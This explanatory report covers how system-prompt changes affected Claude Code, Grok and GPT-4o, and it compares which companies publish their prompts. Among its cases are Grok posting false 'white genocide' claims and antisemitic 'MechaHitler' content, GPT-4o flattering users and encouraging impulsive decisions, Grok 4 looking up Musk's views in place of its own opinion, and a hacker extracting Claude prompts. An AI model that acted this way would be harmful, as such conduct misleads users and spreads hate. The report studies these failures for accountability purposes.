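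While investigating the complaints, Anthropic removed individual lines from the prompt to measure each line's effect, a method called *ablation*, and used a broader set of evaluations than before. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the limit on 20 April. It said the limit had hurt coding quality in combination with other prompt changes, but it did not identify those changes or give the size of the evaluation. With enough evaluations, one is likely to show a drop by chance, though the drop in both models makes that less likely here.

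The limit was live for only four days, so it cannot explain complaints that began in March. The change to reasoning history lasted longer. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation. Anthropic meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, because the saved computation had expired by then and a shorter history would take less compute to process.

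Instead, the software cleared earlier reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session and kept only the latest block. If the user sent a message while the model was using a tool, the software dropped even the reasoning from the current turn. The model became forgetful, repeated itself and chose odd tools. MiniMax's M2 had also performed worse when hosts dropped its reasoning, but here the model's own developer made the mistake.

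The fault got past human and automated code review as well as several kinds of test. It occurred only in resumed sessions, and an unrelated change to the display hid it in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause. Because the three changes affected different users at different times, their combined effect looked like a broad but inconsistent decline.

Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and it continues to test lines by removing them. New tools make prompt changes easier to review and audit. Instructions meant for one model should now go only to that model. Anthropic had written the length limit for Opus 4.7 but also sent it to two older models. Any change that might make a model less capable gets a waiting period and a gradual rollout. More employees will also use the exact version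 of Claude Code that customers have.

### The cost of added constraints

A length limit could make a coding agent worse simply because the model does useful work in the text between tool calls. Another possibility is that following any extra instruction interferes with the task. Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, tested this second idea with constraints that should cost a model nothing:

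1. Give the model a task, and keep the task only if the model solves it.
2. Derive constraints from the successful answer, such as its length or a word it contains.
3. Add five of these constraints to the task, one each for method, length, style, keywords and structure.
4. Measure the share of tasks that the model still solves.

The table shows that share, in per cent, for some of the 21 models. The questions in the middle column require combining several facts.

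| Model | Mathematics | Multi-step questions | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.7 | 85.0 | 92.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 94.8 | 77.4 | 90.1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 94.3 | 83.6 | 50.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 92.8 | 76.4 | 55.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 92.2 | 62.4 | 92.1 |
| GLM-Z1-32B | 89.9 | 66.5 | 38.2 |

Length constraints were among the most harmful. When given only one constraint, the smaller models solved an average of 77.2% of tasks if it concerned length and 85.0% if it concerned structure. Attention to the constraints also tended to be higher in failed answers, although this does not establish that it caused the failures.

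Part of the loss shown in the table is not due to the constraints, at least in mathematics. Qi and colleagues also reworded mathematics tasks to match the length of the constrained versions without adding any constraints. Six models then solved 92.6% to 97.9% of them, rather than 100%. For four of the six, the rewording alone accounted for more than half of the loss seen with constraints. Some failures were also formatting mistakes, such as a missing unit after a correct calculation.

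Post-training seems to matter, but no method was best throughout. Among models built on Qwen2.5, those trained with reinforcement learning tended to be more robust on mathematics than those fine-tuned on long written reasoning. Qi and colleagues call this comparison preliminary, and the models differ in more than their training method. On code, the models fine-tuned on long reasoning did much better than Qwen's ordinary instruction-tuned models, retaining 92.1% of their successes at 32 billion parameters, compared with 55.9% for the instruction-tuned models.

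Qi and colleagues did not test Claude Code, Opus 4.6 or Opus 4.7, and they put the constraints next to the task instead of in a system prompt. Their constraints also described what the model had already done, whereas Anthropic set a limit that required a wordy model to write less than it otherwise would. The study therefore offers only a possible explanation for the drop.

Asking for shorter answers can even improve accuracy. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026) tested 115 problems on which small models had outperformed large ones. Asking for short answers raised the large models' accuracy by 26.3 points on average, though it did not narrow the gap on reading comprehension. Since Hakim chose problems that large models tended to get wrong, almost any change of prompt might have improved accuracy on some of them. A developer who wants shorter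 replies still has to measure their effect on accuracy with the product's own model and tasks.

### Grok in May 2025

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, runs a version of Grok that replies publicly to posts on the social network X. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed its prompt. xAI's statement, quoted in Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, said that the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Grok started to raise false claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's salary and another about how often HBO had renamed its streaming service.

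xAI said that the change violated its policies and that whoever made it had bypassed the review process. The company did not name the person or say what happened to them. It restored the previous prompt and promised to publish its prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review, and have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

A similar change in February had briefly made Grok disregard sources that accused Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that xAI blamed an employee who had previously worked at OpenAI. Two unapproved changes in about three months suggest that xAI's software did not enforce the review.

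Restoring a prompt does not always restore the old behaviour. The Decoder reports that after xAI removed the February instruction, Grok's answers about Musk and Trump remained milder, although the company said it had not changed the prompt again. xAI may have used other controls, such as fine-tuning. On 15 May, Grok questioned the number of Jews killed in the Holocaust. The Decoder suspects this was a side effect of the previous day's prompt edit, which reportedly told Grok to doubt mainstream accounts, but xAI did not confirm a connection.

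### Grok in July 2025

On 6 July, xAI deliberately gave Grok new instructions to assume that subjective viewpoints in the media are biased, and not to avoid politically incorrect claims if it could substantiate them. By 8 July, Grok was praising Hitler, posting antisemitic stereotypes and calling itself "MechaHitler". That day, xAI removed the line about politically incorrect claims and stopped the bot's replies. *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'*, an NPR report carried by Michigan Public, linked the posts to the new instructions.

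xAI later gave a different cause. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), it said that an update to other code, made at about 11 p.m. on 7 July, had unexpectedly added a set of old instructions to Grok's input. The update was live for 16 hours. Using ablations, xAI traced the behaviour to three of the added lines:

- One told Grok to speak bluntly and not to fear offending people who are politically correct.
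- Another told it to reflect the tone, context and language of the post it was answering.
- The third told it to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging.

None of these lines mentions Jews or Hitler, but according to xAI, they led Grok to put engagement with users ahead of its core values and to reinforce hate speech already in a thread. The company removed the old code and rebuilt the surrounding system.

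The episode peaked the day after the code update, which fits this account. But xAI published no figures from its ablations, and the weekend's instructions were also present for part of that time, so the old and new lines may have both contributed to the behavior.

The New York Times tested the prompts more systematically by asking Grok 41 political questions through the API under xAI's successive system prompts. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, Grok declined under the May prompt to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. Under the prompt of 6 July, it named the left. By 11 July, when xAI had told Grok not to trust the mainstream media blindly, more than half of the answers had moved to the right. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues, according to a passage quoted by FlowingData (2025).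 A version for businesses without these instructions gave much more neutral answers, so the prompts were probably responsible for much of the slant.

On 15 July, xAI restored an earlier prompt that allowed politically incorrect answers. It also edited the prompt of its new model, Grok 4, to correct two faults that Willison (2025) records. When users asked the model for its surname, it searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" meme. The July instructions had been quick to delete, but the posts they produced were still affecting this later model through its search results. The model also looked up what Musk or xAI had said when users asked for its own opinion. The new prompt told it to rely on independent analysis.

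### A temporary repair for GPT-4o

Deleting text from a system prompt can remove a fault that the text caused, but some faults come from training. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, made it flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel anger and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this to several training changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, the changes weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery.

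OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was misbehaving. Late that night, OpenAI edited the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began to restore the earlier model, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable.

Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator had posted what appeared to be the system prompt from before and after OpenAI edited it. The old version told the model to "match the user's vibe", and the new one told it to be direct and avoid "sycophantic flattery". An OpenAI employee described the edit as an antidote to a system message with unintended effects, which suggested that the old phrase had caused them. OpenAI later said that the phrase was not the cause and that the edit was a temporary workaround, according to an update by Willison (2025).

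OpenAI's edit to the system prompt left the habit in the model's parameters, so its success depended on how reliably the model followed the instruction in each conversation. OpenAI has not published a measurement of that reliability. The edit was a reasonable stopgap because even an imperfect instruction could help during the day that the rollback took. If OpenAI had kept the updated model and relied on the prompt, users would have encountered the habit whenever the instruction failed.

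### Releasing a prompt edit

These cases support treating a system prompt like other production software. The version a company stores and reviews should be the complete text the model receives. xAI's problem in July came from code outside the main prompt file that added lines to the prompt, so a review of that file alone could have missed them. Automatically comparing the final input with an approved copy would have revealed the extra lines. The deployment system should also block unreviewed edits, since a written policy did not stop the person who changed Grok's prompt in May.

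Testing has to cover abilities that the edit is not meant to change, and detecting a small loss takes many tasks. Suppose an edit lowers a coding agent's success rate from 70% to 67%. If the developer runs each version on a separate set of n tasks, the standard error of the difference is about √(2 · 0.7 · 0.3 / n). With 500 tasks per version, this is 2.9 points, about as large as the loss. Halving the standard error takes roughly 2,000 tasks per version. Using the same tasks for both versions usually reduces the number needed, because differences in difficulty then largely cancel out.

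Removing one line at a time shows what each line does in the current prompt, but it can miss pairs of lines that matter only together. Mason's 22 removable blocks form 231 pairs, but removing several blocks at once, as Mason did, can test many pairs in each run. Lin and Liu recommend repeating such tests whenever the model changes. That also gives the developer a chance to delete instructions written for how an older model behaved.

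A gradual rollout then lets the developer compare users who have the edit with users who don't, and limits the damage if the tests missed something. It works best with one change at a time, because the effects of overlapping changes are hard to tell apart, as happened with Claude Code. The developer also has to measure the right thing. OpenAI tried its GPT-4o update on a small group of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery and launched the update anyway. It now treats such behaviour as a reason to block a release, even when user ratings are good.

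## Hidden and published system prompts

When a chatbot's answers change, the company can check whether someone edited the system prompt, but users mostly can't. Few companies publish the system prompts of their chat apps, and the published versions leave parts out.

### What each company publishes

Anthropic has published the system prompts for its Claude apps since August 2024, starting with three models. Willison (2024), in *Anthropic Release Notes*, welcomed them as a kind of documentation that providers had never thought to publish elsewhere. VentureBeat quoted Anthropic's Alex Albert promising to log later changes to the default prompts on the website and mobile apps. Anthropic has since maintained the archive, keeping older versions alongside the current ones.

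For current models, Anthropic's archive includes only one version of the core prompt, which the company uses in some chats with web search turned off. Other chats use unpublished versions. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, notes that the archive also omits the prompts for Claude Code and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks.

In September 2026, Willison found a sign that Anthropic's published prompts omit some text. The prompt for Claude Fable 5 had mentioned a tool for ending abusive conversations. The published prompt for Fable 5.1 did not, but the model could still output detailed rules for using the tool. Its output placed these rules in separate blocks that follow the core prompt and cover tools, memory, search and files. A model's description of its input is weak evidence, but this one fits Anthropic's acknowledgement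 that unpublished versions exist.

xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts after the unauthorised edit of May 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), its files on GitHub, a site for sharing code, covered Grok 3, Grok 4, the reply bot on X and the text that xAI adds to API requests. But the files have not kept up. In September 2026, the GitHub page of xAI, now called SpaceXAI, dated the last change to 18 November 2025, although the company had updated other projects that month. xAI has released new models in the meantime, including Grok 4.20, so the published prompts are almost certainly out of date.

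xAI's published prompt files had gaps even while the company was maintaining them. xAI blamed Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025 partly on an instruction not to be afraid of offending people, but that line was never in the published history. Willison, in *54 posts tagged “system-prompts”*, judged the manual process inadequate and suggested updating the files automatically whenever xAI deploys a new prompt.

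In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute found no transparency about the system prompts of frontier products at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. In spring 2026, Willison still described Anthropic as the only major laboratory that published the system prompts of its chat products. *OpenAI Policies & Instructions*, a guide from the University of California, San Francisco, names the *Model Spec* as OpenAI's main published document on system instructions.

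The positions of OpenAI and Anthropic are reversed for coding agents. OpenAI publishes the built-in instructions of Codex, so outsiders could read the line about goblins, while Anthropic keeps Claude Code closed. Mistral AI also publishes the prompts of its coding agent, Vibe.

| Company | Prompt of the chat app | Other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One core version per current model, with past versions | Claude Code and Cowork not published |
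| xAI | Published from May 2025, files unchanged since November 2025 | Text added to API requests included in those files |
| OpenAI | Not published | Codex instructions published |
| Google | Not published | Formatting instructions for open Gemma models |
| Meta | Not published | Suggested prompt for open Llama models |

### Text that a provider adds to API requests

Developers who write their own system prompt for the API may not know everything the model receives. In August 2025, Willison sent GPT-5 only the words "current date" through OpenAI's API, and the model gave the correct date. Its weights could not have contained that day's date, so other text in the input must have supplied it. When Willison added a system prompt asking for French, the model gave the date in French, which showed that his prompt had not replaced the hidden text.

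Another user, Tommy Hughes, obtained what appeared to be the full addition. It contained the date, a default level of detail of 3 out of 10, a list of valid channels and a number called "juice". Willison could not confirm the wording but thought it was probably accurate. The text also resembles the system message in OpenAI's Harmony format.

The hidden prompt instructs GPT-5 to defer to developers on length, but a developer who measures how wordy the model is by default is still partly measuring the effect of an instruction. OpenAI's *Model Spec* allows for such unseen additions. Willison asked for official documentation and would have been much more comfortable with the hidden prompt if its exact contents were public. Anthropic says the app prompts it publishes do not apply to its API, but this does not rule out adding other text to API requests.

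### Claude Fable 5.2 and the missing 920,000 characters

In November 2026, *Claude新旗舰刚发，95万字绝密提示词被扒光了* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, compared two texts for Anthropic's new model, Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic had published a prompt of 31,881 characters. Within hours of the release, the hacker Pliny the Liberator posted a text of 953,659 characters. The report concluded that Anthropic had published less than 3.4% of the prompt and concealed the rest.

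Anthropic's text is the core prompt for a chat without web search, whereas Pliny's, according to the report, came from Claude Code, whose prompt Anthropic does not publish. That origin is uncertain, because the text reportedly contains procedures for booking restaurants by phone, claiming expenses and renewing prescriptions, which would suit a general office agent better than a programming tool.

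Most of the longer text also consists of something other than rules of conduct:

| Part of the extracted text | Approximate characters | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on behaviour, memory and safety | 196,000 | 21% |
| Definitions of 128 tools | 330,000 | 35% |
| Manuals for 44 skills | 428,000 | 45% |

The definition of one tool, which displays small web applications, is 37,794 characters long, more than Anthropic's whole published prompt. Comparing only the rules with the published prompt reduces the length ratio from 30 to about 6, and differences between the products presumably explain part of the remaining gap.

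The model may not receive all of this text at once, either. At roughly four characters per token, the text would fill almost a quarter of the model's maximum input of a million tokens before the user typed anything. Software for skills normally loads a manual only when a task needs it. Anthropic has also said that it cut Claude Code's system prompt by 80% for the Fable 5 generation, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt*. That cut is hard to reconcile with a Claude Code prompt of almost a million characters, unless nearly all of them belong to tools and skills.

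Pliny's earlier texts grew in step with the number of tools. The Fable 5 text reportedly had 120,000 characters and 18 tools. 凤凰网's *Fable 5.1遭黑客破解，27万字提示词泄露* (2026) gives 275,000 characters and 46 tools for Fable 5.1, whose published prompt has about 27,000 characters. From Fable 5 to Fable 5.2, the text became eight times as long and the number of tools rose sevenfold. The text's length is therefore a better guide to how many features the product has than to how many rules Anthropic is hiding.

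If the text is genuine, the published archive still omits many of the model's rules. The 196,000 characters of rules reportedly include limits on what the model may store in memory, a ban on making payments even with the user's permission, and instructions to distrust messages that claim to lift its restrictions. Such rules affect users at least as much as the published guidance on tone.

### How far to trust an extracted text

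Extracted prompts are hard to verify, because a language model can easily make up a plausible system prompt. The model may also leave out sections, merge several sources or invent a rule that suits the request. If different people get the same text in separate conversations, that is reasonable evidence that the text is in the input. Willison used this check on the instructions for ChatGPT's study mode, a tutoring feature, and got the same result from several attempts.

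Even when repeated attempts to extract a system prompt return the same text, that text may be incomplete or come from another source. In July 2025, Willison relayed a report that Grok 4 Heavy, xAI's most expensive version at the time, refused to show its prompt, unlike the ordinary Grok 4. Later updates suggested that the display might have failed to show the prompt's markup, or that the model might have searched the web and found the ordinary version's prompt. Nobody outside xAI could tell which explanation was right.

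### What outsiders can't do without the prompt

Scientists normally expect to be able to repeat an experiment with the same inputs, but anyone who tests a chat app with a hidden prompt knows only part of the input. If a second test a week later gives a different result, the cause could be chance, new weights or a new instruction in the hidden prompt.

Separating the last two requires the text. Let f(w, s) be how often a model with weights w and system prompt s shows some behaviour. A new release usually changes both, from w₁ and s₁ to w₂ and s₂, and the total change can be split in two:

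f(w₂, s₂) − f(w₁, s₁) = [f(w₂, s₁) − f(w₁, s₁)] + [f(w₂, s₂) − f(w₂, s₁)]

The total change in behavior is the effect of the new weights under the old prompt plus the effect of the new prompt on the new model. In an invented example, an old model declines 10% of requests for song lyrics, and the new model declines 15% under the old prompt and 90% under the new one. The weights then account for 5 of the 80 percentage points and the prompt for 75. To measure the 15% figure, a researcher needs the old prompt and API access to the new model. If the prompts are hidden, the researcher can observe only the total change.

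The prompt for Fable 5.1 contains an example in which a parent asks for a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog, and the model declines to draw Sonic but offers a skateboarding axolotl. Willison sent the same request and received nearly the same reply, including the axolotl. Someone who had not read the prompt might have thought the axolotl was a quirk of training, as OpenAI's goblins were. The New York Times could likewise test Grok under successive prompts because xAI had published them.

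Published versions also let people notice unannounced changes. Willison keeps Anthropic's prompts in a form that shows every difference between versions. Between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, Anthropic added the ban on reproducing lyrics within days of news that two music publishers were suing it, and Willison doubts that this was a coincidence. According to an automatic summary of the same comparison, Anthropic also made a change that is less visible to users. It dropped explicit rules against encouraging dependence, for example by inviting the user to continue the conversation. The model may still avoid doing so because of its training, but researchers who study emotional reliance on chatbots now know which two versions to compare.

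Outsiders can't check some promises without reading the system prompt, such as OpenAI's commitment not to use system messages to undermine the model's objectivity. They can look for slanted answers, but slant can also come from training, so they would need to see the system messages to know whether OpenAI had told the model to slant its answers.

### Hidden information about the user

A system prompt may also contain facts about the person using the product, for example from a memory feature. Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025), in *Position is Power*, tested whether it matters where such information appears. They used six models from 2024, one larger and one smaller model from each of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They tested these with 50 descriptions of people based on categories that European data protection law covers, such as religion, health and political opinion.

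In the first experiment, the model learned that the user belonged to one group and then wrote 200 words about another. The researchers repeated this for every combination of groups. A separate program scored how negative each description was. For each described group j, they took the range over all audiences i:

Bⱼ = maxᵢ sᵢⱼ − minᵢ sᵢⱼ

Here s is the negativity score. If the model's description of centrists scores 0.60 for the audience that gets the harshest version and 0.05 for the audience that gets the mildest, the range is 0.55. The measure of bias is the average range over all 50 groups. The table shows how much higher this average was when the user's identity was in the system prompt instead of the user's message.

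| Developer | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | −0.003 | 0.127 |
| Anthropic | 0.227 | 0.335 |
| Google | 0.062 | 0.197 |

Bias was higher with the system prompt in five of the six models, and the difference was greater in each company's larger model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet described centrists as lacking courage when the system prompt identified the user as a nationalist, and as defenders of an unjust status quo when it identified the user as a socialist. When users gave the same identities in their own messages, the model gave both a similar, fairly neutral description.

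In the second experiment, the models ranked four cases by priority in 40 scenarios, including organ transplants and disaster relief. In every model except Claude 3.5 Haiku, putting the user's identity in the system prompt moved the rankings further from those produced when no identity was given.

The design does not isolate the effect of position, however. The user's message contained only "I am" followed by the identity, while the system prompt stated who the user was and also included an instruction to answer in a way that "stays true to the nature of this identity". That extra instruction encourages the model to adopt the user's supposed outlook, which could explain much of the difference. A fair test would put identical wording in both places. The models are also old, and newer ones may behave differently.

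The experiment does support the more modest claim that a sentence the user never sees can change how a model describes other people and whom it puts first. Neumann and colleagues add that several companies may each contribute a layer to the prompt while seeing only their own, so perhaps nobody knows the whole text. They want auditors to examine system prompts along with models.

### What a model may say about a confidential prompt

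Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, Claude may keep the contents of a system prompt confidential, but it should acknowledge that the prompt exists if someone asks. If the garden shop's assistant is Claude, it may decline to repeat its instructions to a customer, but it should refuse an instruction to say that it has no system prompt. Claude should also tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't say why, so that they can look elsewhere.

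OpenAI's *Model Spec* takes a similar position. The October 2025 edition treats developer and system messages as privileged by default, so the model should avoid repeating them word for word. It must not misrepresent its instructions, though, and should openly decline instead of giving a false or deliberately vague answer. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compared the October 2026 edition with its predecessor and found the two similar in philosophy and practice.

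Users can't rely on this behaviour completely, because both companies have to train it into their models and deployers may ask for something else. Neumann and colleagues quote a prompt that Microsoft suggested to customers of its Azure service, which tells the model to decline to discuss its rules because they are "confidential and permanent". This reply truthfully reveals that rules exist, but "permanent" is misleading because a developer can change a system prompt at any time.

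A model's account of its input can also be unreliable without any instruction to hide it. 凤凰网 describes a test in which Pliny placed a remark about liking turtles in a hidden field that normally holds a setting. Claude twice reported a blank message, then guessed "turtle" when asked to name Pliny's favourite animal. 凤凰网 treats this as a lie, but Claude may have meant only that the visible message was empty, since it had no reason to expect a user's words in the hidden field.

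### The case for keeping prompts secret

Hiding a system prompt can protect commercial work. For a small developer, the prompt may be most of the product, and anyone could copy a custom GPT in a minute if its prompt were public. This argument is strong for the garden shop but much weaker for a company whose product depends on a model that competitors can't copy from a prompt. Anthropic has published its core prompts for more than two years while continuing to release new models.

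Secrecy also protects companies less than they may hope, since versions of the prompts for Fable 5.1 and 5.2 appeared within hours of each release. Competitors with time and skill can study these versions. Ordinary users and careful researchers are worse off, because they either go without the text or rely on an unconfirmed version.

A system prompt may describe which requests the company blocks and what signs of abuse the model should watch for, which could help an attacker get around the rules. This is a fair reason to withhold those particular lines, but not instructions about tone, political topics or product recommendations. Models often reveal their prompts, so a safeguard that depends on secrecy is fragile. Companies can put the most sensitive checks in separate software, where the chat model can't leak them, and mark where they have removed text from the published prompt.

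The model's input may contain private information, such as a customer's name, order history or stored memories, and a developer's prompt may mention unreleased products. Nobody needs to publish these details. Anthropic's published prompt uses a placeholder where the software fills in the current date, and placeholders can also replace personal data, so readers can see what kind of information the model receives without seeing whose it is.

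OpenAI holds that a description of intended behaviour serves the public better than the prompts themselves. It provides transparency "primarily" through the *Model Spec* and promises more when system messages or local laws significantly change how a model behaves, especially if this could affect fundamental rights. A specification explains the reasons for rules and covers behaviour that comes from training, which no prompt would reveal. But OpenAI says that its production models do not yet fully reflect the document. The document also does not show what instructions a model received on a given day, as a published prompt would.

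Published prompts can also mislead. Readers may believe that Anthropic's core prompt is complete, or infer from xAI's unchanged files that Grok's instructions have not changed since November 2025. A partial prompt is still more useful than none if the company lists what it has left out and dates each version, as Anthropic now partly does.

For a mass-market chat app, the case for publishing the behavioural rules seems stronger than the case against. Millions of people depend on the rules, their wording has modest commercial value, and a company can remove sensitive details before publishing. Small developers have better reasons for secrecy. They could still tell users what their assistant will not discuss, and a provider could let them publish a version number that changes whenever the prompt does. Researchers would then know that tests run before and after a prompt change are not comparable,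 although the number would not explain a change in behaviour.

### What the rules require

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes furthest. Under Measure 7.1, as quoted by the Future of Life Institute, signatories must provide the system prompt and describe how they intend a model to operate, including its principles, how it ranks different instructions and which topics it should refuse. They submit this information in a Model Report to the European Commission's AI Office. A signatory may have to publish a summary, but it can leave out sensitive commercial information, so the public has no general right to read the prompt.

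The measure is in the code's chapter on safety and security, which applies only to the most capable models. Signing the code is voluntary. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed all of it in 2025, xAI signed only this chapter, and Meta declined. Companies that don't sign must show another way that they comply with the AI Act, the law behind the code. The Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models under that law from August 2026.

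A US executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, set conditions for language models that federal agencies buy. Developers must not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A vendor can show that it is open about such judgements by disclosing the model's system prompt, specifications, evaluations or other documents. The order told officials to avoid demanding model weights or other sensitive technical data where practicable.

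In December 2025, the White House budget office issued guidance for carrying out the order and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. Agencies must obtain basic documents, such as a usage policy and a description of the model, and may ask for more detail. A company can therefore sell to the government without publishing its prompt, and it discloses information to the agency that buys the model. Users of the company's consumer app gain no right to see the prompt or that information.
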